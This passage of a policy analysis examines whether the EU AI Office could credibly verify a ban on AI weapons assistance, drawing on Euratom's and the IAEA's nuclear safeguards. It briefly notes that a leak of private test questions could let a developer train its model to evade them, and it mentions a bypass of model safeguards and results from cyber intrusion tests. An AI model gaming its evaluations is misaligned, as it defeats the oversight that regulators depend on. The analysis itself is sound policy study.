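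This doesn't make LNE a security service. CNIL and 19 foreign partners signed the same cyber risk analysis, which is about defending AI systems. LNE says it has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations. Few public laboratories in Europe have as much experience. LNE could hardly suppress a finding on its own, since the Commission would hold the results.

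A leak is a more realistic danger. If someone in the French administration passed the private test questions to a French developer, the developer could train its model to refuse them. Commission staff could reduce this risk by withholding some questions from all contractors, but with about 40 people, they would find it hard to write enough good ones.

SecureBio, an American non-profit, writes biological tests for the Office. It describes this work as its second major government contract for such tests, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce (SecureBio, 2026). Working for both clients is not evidence of bias. Few well-known organisations make such tests, and SecureBio may be useful to the Office because another government has already relied on it.

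But if the EU and the United States use the same questions, they will tend to miss the same dangerous models. Suppose a test misses 30 percent of models that would help with a pathogen. Two separate tests of that quality, with independent errors, would both miss only 9 percent of them. If both governments used one test, they would both miss 30 percent, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. SecureBio will bring existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework, and will also develop new ones. The new tests would add more to what the United States already knows, provided that SecureBio didn't sell them to both governments.

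Reliance on contractors may also leave the Office with test results that its own staff can't fully judge. A consortium that writes the questions, grades the answers and advises on the threshold strongly influences the conclusion, even if a Commission official signs it. The Office's in-house alternative is at an early stage. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, citing the German news site Heise. On 23 November the scientific panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity, discussed what its first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks should cover, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

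The Office also depends on member states for access to classified information, because they vet Commission staff for security clearances. A government that shares a secret with the Commission controls who else may see it. If graders needed classified knowledge to judge a model's answer about a nerve agent, a government would have to provide either the documents or the graders. The Office makes its decisions independently of security ministries, but it would have to rely on them for some of its evidence.

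### What Anthropic's refusal showed

The UK's AI Security Institute has no power to demand a model, yet for three years it had better access to American models than any EU body. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which the institute had not received for testing before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports, citing the Financial Times, that this was the first time the institute had been left out of such tests of an Anthropic model.

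Anthropic gave no public reason for refusing Britain access to its new model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which also relays Financial Times reporting, says that only vetted American organisations received the model at first. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold it, but nobody had confirmed this. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after someone found a way around their safeguards.

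The refusal wasn't general. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same month. But on 25 September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute its new models. Martino Lena points out that a few days after the Mythos 5.1 refusal, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. She argues that in such cases good faith and commercial incentives are substituting for a regulator.

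The Office can threaten a fine, whereas the British institute can only ask for access, but the Office's powers might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. If only American organisations could use the model, Anthropic could argue that it had not placed it on the EU market and that Article 92 therefore didn't apply. The Office might answer that a product already on sale in Europe used the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, but it would need Anthropic's documents to prove this.

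American export controls could be a harder obstacle. Commission staff must be EU citizens, so a US ban on foreign users would cover practically all of them. A company could then face an EU order to give them access to its model and a US order not to. Because the US could jail its managers, the company would probably obey the US order, withdraw the model from Europe if necessary, and argue in court that any EU fine was unfair. The Commission had no means of lifting the June restrictions. When they took effect, it said that security was a shared problem and that measures shouldn't discriminate against partners, Minval Politika reports.

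The British institute's arrangement was most valuable before release, when a developer can still change or delay the model, whereas the Office's clearest right to test begins once a model is on the market. Voluntary access has so far produced more published testing than compulsory access, but a company can end it without giving a reason, perhaps when a new model is dangerous enough to interest another government.

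If an institute monitoring a weapons ban depended on companies' consent, its record would have gaps, and outsiders couldn't tell why a company had refused. The model might have been dangerous, the company might have been responding to an American request, or it might have been short of time before the launch. Refusing the AI Office would at least have a legal consequence, so outsiders could draw a firmer conclusion from a refusal.

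### The case for national institutes

National institutes are stronger on expertise. The British one, for example, had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and it recruits people of nearly all nationalities, Transformer reports. The government let it pay more than ordinary civil service posts. It started with 100 million pounds, more than double the Office's 46.5 million euros, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank.

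That investment has produced detailed results. In May 2026 the institute reported on tests of a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that testers or models try to break into (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The model completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the true success rate on the second range could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But the result shows that the model can complete the range, which matters more for a weapons question than the exact rate.

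The result came only a month after the first version of Mythos Preview, so the same model had become more dangerous without a new launch. An institute that tests successive versions can notice this. The AI Office could in principle repeat an evaluation under Article 92, but each request for access needs a formal decision with reasons. The British institute also found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with the 8 months it had estimated in November 2025. A supervisor needs such trends to judge how soon a clean test result will be out of date.

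National institutes have an even clearer advantage in access to secret information. France's defence and security secretariat coordinates the state's planning against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and ANSSI sees real intrusions into French networks. The British institute partners with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body. France, Germany and Spain each have at least one laboratory that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has designated to analyse samples. Specialists at such organisations know which published methods fail, so they can tell a workable answer from one that only sounds expert. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has nuclear laboratories, but it has much less to offer on nerve agents or dangerous pathogens.

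A company may also speak more openly to an institute that can't fine it. If a model gives a tester a worrying answer, the developer's engineers can ask the British institute for a second opinion. Before they contact the AI Office, the company's lawyers will want to review the message, because Article 91 requests and fining proceedings could follow. The structured dialogue with the Office reduces this caution, but the Office can still impose a fine. A national institute might therefore hear about a problem weeks earlier, and in a weapons case those weeks could matter more than a later fine.

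These strengths help an institute find more of the violations, but they do little to assure other states that it will report what it finds, and close ties to defence scientists may add to that doubt. France's institute would probably be better than the AI Office at recognising when a Chinese or American model helps with a cyber weapon. But if the model came from a French company or was used by the French state, other governments would have good reason to want a second opinion.

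Not all national institutes have these strengths. AESIA lacks the British institute's staff and INESIA's access to secret information, and Germany's relevant knowledge is spread among several ministries. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. This would let smaller countries borrow what they lack, but if the French institute did most of the work, the smaller institutes would be endorsing its conclusions with little ability to check them.

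### Supervising companies while promoting them

The AI Office also has to help European AI companies succeed. *The European AI Office*, on the portal data.europa.eu, describes its mission as supporting "those building Europe's AI future". According to EUbusiness, one of its units funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme to develop generative models and build them into products, and another helps set up AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to computing power. The head of the Office is responsible for both these units and the one that would test the models.

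Pressure to promote European AI is growing. In May 2026, the main political groups in the European Parliament warned against dependence on American models, and one member demanded priority for European companies, according to Agence Europe. In November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists asked EU leaders for a dedicated AI budget and "binding cuts to red tape", according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). They also wanted EU institutions to favour European AI suppliers when buying technology.

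The Commission may soon also have a financial interest in the companies it regulates. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* reports that the Commission is working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in AI companies. The article also describes a December 2026 summit in Paris where von der Leyen appeared with European heads of government and the heads of companies including Mistral. If the fund bought shares in Mistral, the Commission would own part of a company that it might have to fine or order off the market. No such purchase has been announced, and the Commission could place the fund under separate management.

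The conflict of interest is real but easy to overstate. Many regulators promote the industry they supervise, and a supervisor that understands companies may find problems sooner. The incentive also depends on the company, since leniency toward Mistral would protect a European investment, while strictness toward OpenAI might help Mistral compete. In a weapons case, outsiders would have most reason to doubt the Office if it cleared a European model or accused an American one.

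### Washington and the slow pace of cases

The Commission faces the opposite pressure over American companies. The Trump administration has reacted sharply whenever the EU has enforced its digital laws against them, most recently in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google. According to Dagens PS, Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, fears that Washington will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

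Those reactions have targeted specific companies and people. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened to restrict European service companies if the EU continued its alleged discrimination against American firms. It named Mistral, Siemens and Capgemini among the possible targets. Capgemini leads the consortium that designs the AI Office's cyber tests. The US government could therefore punish a European contractor in a dispute over an American model, although it has not linked its threat to Capgemini's testing work. In the same month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

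Trade policy has affected the timing of at least one Commission decision. In September 2025 the Commission held back a fine against Google over online advertising after its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports. It imposed the fine, of nearly 3 billion euros, a few days later. In July 2026 it fined Google another 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. American pressure evidently hasn't stopped the Commission from fining large companies, but it is much harder to know how many cases that pressure has delayed or prevented.

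Cases under the Digital Services Act can take years even when the Commission is willing to act. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of 120 million euros, in December 2025. In January 2026 it opened another case against X over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had produced, Help Net Security reports. Possible causes of the two-year wait include politics, the newness of the law, and the company's right to see the file and reply. A provider in a weapons case would have the same rights, and there would also be an argument over how to handle dangerous evidence. By the time the case ended, the provider would probably have replaced the model several times.

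Christoph notes that the Digital Services Act team also had a larger staff than the AI Office and, unlike it, had experience of enforcing EU competition law. European Business Review reported Virkkunen's promise that the team would reach 200 people by the end of the following year, and complained that the AI Office's smaller staff also had to cover international coordination and "AI for societal good".

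The New York Times reported in September 2026, according to Uuk's newsletter, that von der Leyen and her fellow commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting alone. The newsletter also quotes Voss, an ally of von der Leyen, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Headlines may also distort the Commission's priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, defending a broad approach to risk, told Dagens PS that the Commission shouldn't devote all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control. Her warning also applies to biological weapons, which had produced no public incident comparable to the attack on Hugging Face.

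Political pressure is strongest at the end of a case, when commissioners vote on a fine or a model's withdrawal. It is weaker while a few specialists are running tests that nobody outside knows about. The risk for a weapons ban is therefore that evaluators find a problem and the Commission delays or softens the public finding. Requiring the results to be published by a fixed date would reduce this risk more than extra staff would.

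### A separate agency

The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 called for an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Member state governments and the Commission preferred a structure inside the Commission, and the final Act adopted one. Majone had proposed independent European agencies in 2000.

A separate agency could drop the promotional work, protect its director with a fixed term, and publish test results without a vote of the commissioners. EU law limits how much discretion the legislator may give such a body, a limit that goes back to the *Meroni* judgment of 1958. In 2014, the Court of Justice accepted that an agency could take binding decisions if the law defined its powers precisely and courts could review its decisions. An agency that tested models against a written definition of weapons assistance would fit these conditions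 quite well. The Commission could keep the more political decision of whether to take a model off the market.

However, independence from the Commission might bring the agency closer to security services. Member states usually hold most of the seats on an EU agency's management board. At ENISA, for example, France's seat has gone to ANSSI, part of the defence and security secretariat. If the new agency's board followed this pattern, bodies like ANSSI and Italy's cybersecurity agency would help choose its director and approve its budget. The drafters could avoid this by giving the seats to independent scientists, but governments would have to agree to give up that influence.

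An agency wouldn't solve the hiring problem by itself either, because most EU agencies use the same staff rules and pay scales as the Commission. The European Central Bank sets its own pay, and a new AI agency would need a similar exemption to compete with the British institute. An agency would also take years to build. The Commission proposed an EU authority against money laundering in July 2021. The authority began work in July 2025 and won't supervise any financial firms directly until 2028. On that timetable, an AI agency proposed in early 2027 would start supervising companies around the end of 2033.

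A cheaper option would be to protect the testers' independence inside the Commission, as the EU has done for its anti-fraud office, OLAF, since 1999. OLAF is part of the Commission, but its director-general may not take instructions on investigations, and a committee of outside experts monitors its independence. In 2012 an OLAF investigation led to the departure of a serving commissioner, John Dalli, though the committee criticised how OLAF had conducted it. OLAF reports its findings and leaves sanctions to others. Unit A3 could similarly test models and publish dated results while the commissioners decided on penalties. It would still need more staff, and security-cleared specialists on loan from the member states, but the EU would not have to wait for a new agency.

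## Would states outside the EU accept its word?

States outside the EU would probably accept the AI Office's findings about a weapons ban only if someone they trusted could check them. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, gained their acceptance this way. Its inspectors, who work for the European Commission as the AI Office's staff do, check civil nuclear material in the EU. In the 1960s the Soviet Union refused to take Euratom's word, and the dispute held up the inspection article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for years. It ended only when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, won the right to make its own measurements in Euratom countries.

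### How Euratom checks nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, operators of reactors and fuel plants record what enters, leaves and stays on site, and report it to the Commission. Commission inspectors compare the records with what they find, take samples and fix seals to containers. Article 81 gives them access at all times to the places, data and people concerned, which is far more access than the AI Office can demand from a model provider. If an operator breaks the rules, the Commission can impose penalties up to taking away its nuclear material.

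Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty excludes material for defence needs from safeguards once an operator is specially processing it for that purpose. Fischer (2007) writes in *Nuclear Safeguards* that Euratom covered only the civil activities of France and the United Kingdom, its two nuclear-armed members at the time. He also points out that the treaty, unlike the charters of the other safeguards systems, doesn't forbid diverting material to weapons. The inspectors only check that owners use material as they said they would.

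The AI Office has much the same gaps, since the AI Act leaves out national security uses and doesn't ban weapons assistance.

### The charge of self-inspection

The United States was Euratom's first outside backer. Western Europe needed American nuclear fuel and technology, so it gave Euratom safeguards that met American demands. In 1958 some officials in Washington still wanted the IAEA to inspect these exports. Others preferred Euratom because it would strengthen Western European unity, and they won, according to Fischer. Washington therefore accepted Euratom's inspectors before they had a record to judge. The IAEA's first director general, the American Sterling Cole, fought the decision. He called it self-inspection and warned that other regions would ask for the same, starting with a "Latinatom".

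Moscow had no such reasons. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons would promise never to make them, and the Soviets worried most about West Germany. Bunn (2006), an American negotiator at the talks, describes them in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*. The Soviets insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France, which they accepted as a nuclear-weapon state. West Germany and Italy objected to IAEA inspectors because some might be Soviet nationals.

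According to an IAEA account, Euratom's non-nuclear members, backed by the Commission, demanded that the Community's safeguards count as equal to the IAEA's and that the IAEA exempt these states from its own. Industrial states also feared that inspectors would spy on their companies. In August 1965 the Americans tried to satisfy everyone with a draft that required "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards". Their next draft, in 1966, left out inspection. In April 1967 the Soviets were still insisting that the treaty mention the IAEA and not Euratom, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (1967).

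Both sides would have the same fears in talks on an AI weapons ban. Outside governments would suspect the Commission of being lenient with member states, while European governments would hesitate to let an American or Chinese evaluator inspect Mistral.

### The bookkeeper and the auditor

Bunn recalls that an official at the American arms control agency proposed a compromise in which Euratom's inspectors would act like a company's own bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books. Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation suggested that states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states", which let Euratom negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty. Neither delegation had authority to agree to the joint draft, so each reported it home as the other side's proposal.

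According to the U.S. Department of State's declassified history, the German ambassador to NATO still objected to the compromise, saying that Euratom was a supranational body and so didn't fit the words "other States". Italy complained that the text did not treat Euratom and the IAEA as equivalent. But the Soviets needed Euratom's cooperation. The American negotiator William Foster had told them that Euratom owned all the fissionable material for peaceful purposes in its countries, and that even national officials could not inspect four facilities without its consent.

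The Euratom states gained leverage by signing the NPT but delaying ratification until the IAEA offered acceptable terms. They also had a reason to settle because, as Fischer explains, once the NPT was in force the United States could no longer legally supply fuel to Belgian, Italian and West German reactors until those countries accepted full IAEA safeguards. No government has comparable leverage over European AI, though the United States could try to gain it through its exports of advanced chips.

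The parties signed the agreement in April 1973, and the IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), usually known as INFCIRC/193. Article 3 commits Euratom to help ascertain that nobody diverts material to nuclear weapons, a purpose the Euratom Treaty lacked. When the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, it must make "independent measurements and observations" and take account of how effective Euratom's system is.

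A protocol to the agreement divides the work:

- Euratom collects the operators' reports, checks them and sends the IAEA monthly accounts.
- It tells the IAEA in advance what its inspectors will examine, so that the IAEA can use statistical sampling to decide which inspections to attend.
- IAEA inspectors normally watch Euratom's inspectors at work, but may act themselves if watching isn't enough.
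- Both bodies normally take their samples from the same randomly chosen batches.

Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, written at the time, described this as a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. Fischer wrote that the thin layer is enough if the samples are truly random and the IAEA can check both the operator's measurements and Euratom's. The protocol also caps the IAEA's routine inspections, but only while Euratom keeps sending its reports and doing its share of the inspecting. Euratom thus gets lighter treatment than a less capable inspectorate would.

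### One job, one person

For nearly two decades the two inspectorates duplicated much of each other's work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo estimate in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the inspectorates took more than 600 samples in 1990, though about half as many would have been enough. At one German plant that made uranium fuel, the IAEA alone spent 450 person-days a year.

In April 1992 the IAEA and the Commission agreed on a partnership based on "one job, one person". One inspector from either body does each task, and quality controls let both rely on the result. The two share laboratories and equipment, and review surveillance recordings together in Luxembourg. Under the partnership, the German plant took 65 IAEA person-days a year. Across Euratom's non-nuclear states, IAEA inspection fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200, although the closure of two large facilities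 accounts for part of the drop. Thorstensen and Chitumbo worked for the IAEA, so they had some reason to present the partnership as a success.

Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, told its Board of Governors that member states would accept a genuine partnership with Euratom but not the delegation of the IAEA's tasks to it. The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions. The same principle could save much expert time in testing AI models, because few people can judge an answer about nerve agents. A specialist from one body could run a test while the other body recorded it and checked that the model was the right version.

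### Argentina and Brazil

Brazil and Argentina, neighbours with a history of nuclear rivalry, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). ABACC normally sends inspectors from each country to plants in the other. This reverses home-state bias, because each inspector comes from the country that a hidden programme would threaten most.

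Even so, in December 1991 the two states and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA (IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 between the Republic of Argentina* (1994)), so the rest of the world didn't have to rely on ABACC alone. The agreement makes the IAEA responsible for full safeguards in both countries, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The IAEA and ABACC can each verify compliance independently. A joint declaration the United Nations circulated for ABACC's 25th anniversary reports more than 2,500 inspections, or about 100 a year.

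The AI Office could copy the crossover inside the EU by not sending French evaluators to a French company. That might satisfy Germany or Poland, but the Chinese government would still see an EU team testing an EU company.

### Plutonium can be counted

The nuclear settlement worked partly because inspectors can express their conclusion as a quantity. Suppose a plant's records show 500 kilograms of plutonium at the start of the year, 200 received and 180 shipped, so it should hold 520. If inspectors find 517, then 3 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". If the measurement error is 4 kilograms either way, the result is consistent with no loss. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, so every government can see how much the uncertainty matters.

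INFCIRC/193 has a formula for ranking uranium for inspection. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, inspectors multiply the weight by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of reactor fuel at 4 percent counts as 1.6 "effective kilograms", while 20 kilograms at 90 percent count as 16.2.

AI models have no such balance. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing from the accounts. Nobody has a formula for converting a model's answers about pathogens into effective kilograms either. A set of weights also becomes more dangerous when someone finds a better way to prompt it, whereas the amount of plutonium in a sealed container does not grow.

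Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and the computation used for training. A treaty body could compare a developer's declared training runs with its electricity use and hardware records, much as the IAEA compares a state's records of nuclear material with its actual stocks. These checks would help find large undeclared models, but would miss a small model trained on virology data or a downloaded model that a laboratory had trained slightly further.

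Counting has also failed when a state hid whole sites. In 1991 inspectors discovered an extensive nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that IAEA safeguards had not detected. The safeguards had covered only nuclear plants that governments declared, and the IAEA later sought access to states' wider nuclear activities. The AI Office would be in the position the IAEA was in before 1991, because it mostly learns of models that providers report to it or sell.

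Fischer's thin layer of sampling transfers better. Suppose the Office runs 3,000 tests on a model, and an international body picks 60 of the transcripts at random for its own specialists to grade. If the Office had misgraded or altered 5 percent of the transcripts, the sample would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 2 percent. Sampling would therefore probably expose repeated cover-ups but miss a single suppressed answer, and one answer that helps with weapons is enough to break an absolute ban. The body would also need to question the model directly, since a sample of transcripts can't reveal a test that the Office chose not to run.

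### What the Office may show other governments

The AI Office could not freely share its transcripts with states outside the EU. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as its inspections and public and national security. Paragraph 5 allows it to exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities of third countries" if the exchange is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements, and if the Commission or the member state already has a confidentiality arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate protection.

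These conditions would make it hard to share the material with the bodies that would want it. Neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a regulator, so the two foreign bodies best able to judge the Office's evidence might not qualify. The Cyberspace Administration of China is a regulator, but the Commission would struggle to defend an arrangement that sent it an American company's secrets. An international treaty body isn't an authority of a third country.

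The rule leaves the Commission some room. Article 78 preserves its right to exchange information and issue warnings in cross-border cooperation, so it could probably warn the UK, without sharing the evidence, that a model gives dangerous help. A provider could agree to let the Office pass on its documents. The Office could also publish a dated test report of the kind described earlier. But a government that received only a warning or test figures would still have to take the Office's word.

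Confidentiality did not stop other states from accepting Euratom's findings, because the IAEA's own inspectors had seen the evidence. Under Article 6 of INFCIRC/193, the IAEA may not pass what it learns in Euratom countries to other states, and it may publish only summaries, and only if those concerned consent. Under Article 8, its inspectors can examine especially sensitive plant designs on Euratom's premises, without taking copies away.

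An AI treaty could use the same method for dangerous answers. Foreign specialists would read the transcripts in a secure room in Brussels and take nothing away. Showing a document still counts as disclosure, so the EU would have to conclude suitable confidentiality arrangements or amend Article 78. An answer about a pathogen may also be short enough for the specialists to memorise.

### Washington, Beijing and the network

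The US government has so far treated EU enforcement against American technology companies mainly as a trade dispute, and has responded with the threats and visa ban described in the previous section. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

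In the same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He meant using AI to check on biological weapons, not checking AI models. But his proposal suggests that Washington objects less to verification than to having someone else run it.

China's view of the AI Office is harder to establish. The Commission's requests apparently reached some Chinese companies, but no formal Chinese protest is publicly known. China has objected to other EU investigations, and in January 2025 its commerce ministry concluded that the EU's inquiries into foreign subsidies were a barrier to trade and investment. That July, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Since China wants its own global body, it is unlikely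 to let a European one decide whether it has kept a treaty.

China might still believe the Office if it reported that American models complied with the ban, since the EU has little reason to favor American companies. The Soviet Union, by contrast, distrusted Euratom's inspections because Euratom was inspecting its own members.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest thing to a common forum. Christoph reports that its members are developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. In their first joint test, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. Agreed methods would make it easier for one government to use another's findings. But the network can't demand access to a model or rule on compliance, and China isn't a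 member.

Advice from within the EU points partly in another direction. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors issued the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They recommended that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and "non-European actors" that develop it, and reduce its strategic dependencies. They also called for independent evaluations and international cooperation.

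More European expertise would reduce the Office's reliance on American contractors, but it wouldn't necessarily make the Office more credible abroad. The US and Chinese governments want to know whether an evaluator is independent of Europe, and a policy of technological sovereignty gives them a reason to doubt that the Office is.

### Three ways to use the Office

| Arrangement | Who outside the EU could check the Office's work | What it would require | Whom it would probably convince |
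|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office as sole certifier for the EU | Nobody | An amended AI Act | Member states, perhaps close allies |
| Joint evaluations with national institutes | The foreign institutes taking part | Confidentiality arrangements and agreed methods | The governments taking part |
| AI Office as regional inspector under an international body | The international body, with its own tests | A treaty, a new body and an amended AI Act | Most parties to the treaty |

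Making the Office the sole certifier would be the quickest arrangement to set up, because the EU could do it alone. Euratom's non-nuclear members demanded the same role for Euratom in the 1960s and failed to get it. Foreign governments do sometimes accept European inspections without repeating them. Under an agreement that took effect in 2017, the American medicines regulator relies on EU member states' inspections of drug factories, and European authorities rely on American ones. But the Americans first assessed every national inspectorate, which took until July 2019, and both sides saved money by avoiding duplicate visits. A mistake about a treaty violation would also be much harder to correct than a mistake about a drug factory.

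Of the options that involve outsiders, joint evaluations could begin soonest. The Office would provide the legal power to demand access to a model, and a national institute would provide its weapons specialists. Each would keep its own record and publish its own conclusion. The Commission could perhaps appoint a British specialist as an independent expert under Article 92, which would avoid sending files to London, though the specialist couldn't report the details home. Inside the EU, the French institute could take part in the same way, but a joint report on a French model would carry little weight abroad without a foreign partner. China would gain nothing from joint evaluations unless it took part, and American companies would probably resist if it did.

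The third arrangement is closest to Euratom's. The Office would do most of the testing in the EU, and the international body would choose some of the evaluations at random, attend them, regrade transcripts and test models with its own questions. By the earlier rough estimate, all the testing would take 150 people, so the body would need about 15 specialists for the EU if it repeated a tenth of the work, which is a realistic number to recruit. Like the IAEA, the body should also be able to report that it could not verify compliance. Otherwise, a government could obstruct an inspection and still claim a clean result.

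Other states would want the same terms, as Cole predicted. *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (The Japan Times, 2012) reports that Japan argued in 1969 for equality with the nuclear powers, then asked for the same treatment as Euratom when the United States resisted. In 1973 Japan obtained agreement in principle to the same inspection methods and workload. The United States and China would surely ask for their own institutes to be recognised as inspectors too. The treaty could adopt the IAEA's criterion, which sets the inspection effort partly by how independent the local inspectorate is of the operators. A Chinese institute testing a Chinese state laboratory would face many more repeat tests than the AI Office testing a private company.

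Defence laboratories would remain the hardest part, but INFCIRC/193 offers more than the AI Act does. If a Euratom state without nuclear weapons wants to use nuclear material for a permitted military purpose, such as a submarine reactor, Article 14 requires it to tell the IAEA and make clear that it won't use the material for weapons. The IAEA learns the total quantity and composition of the material, but no military secrets. An AI treaty could similarly require a state to declare any model it withdrew from inspection for defence use, along with the computation used to train it. Other governments would know how many such models each state had declared, but not what the models could do.
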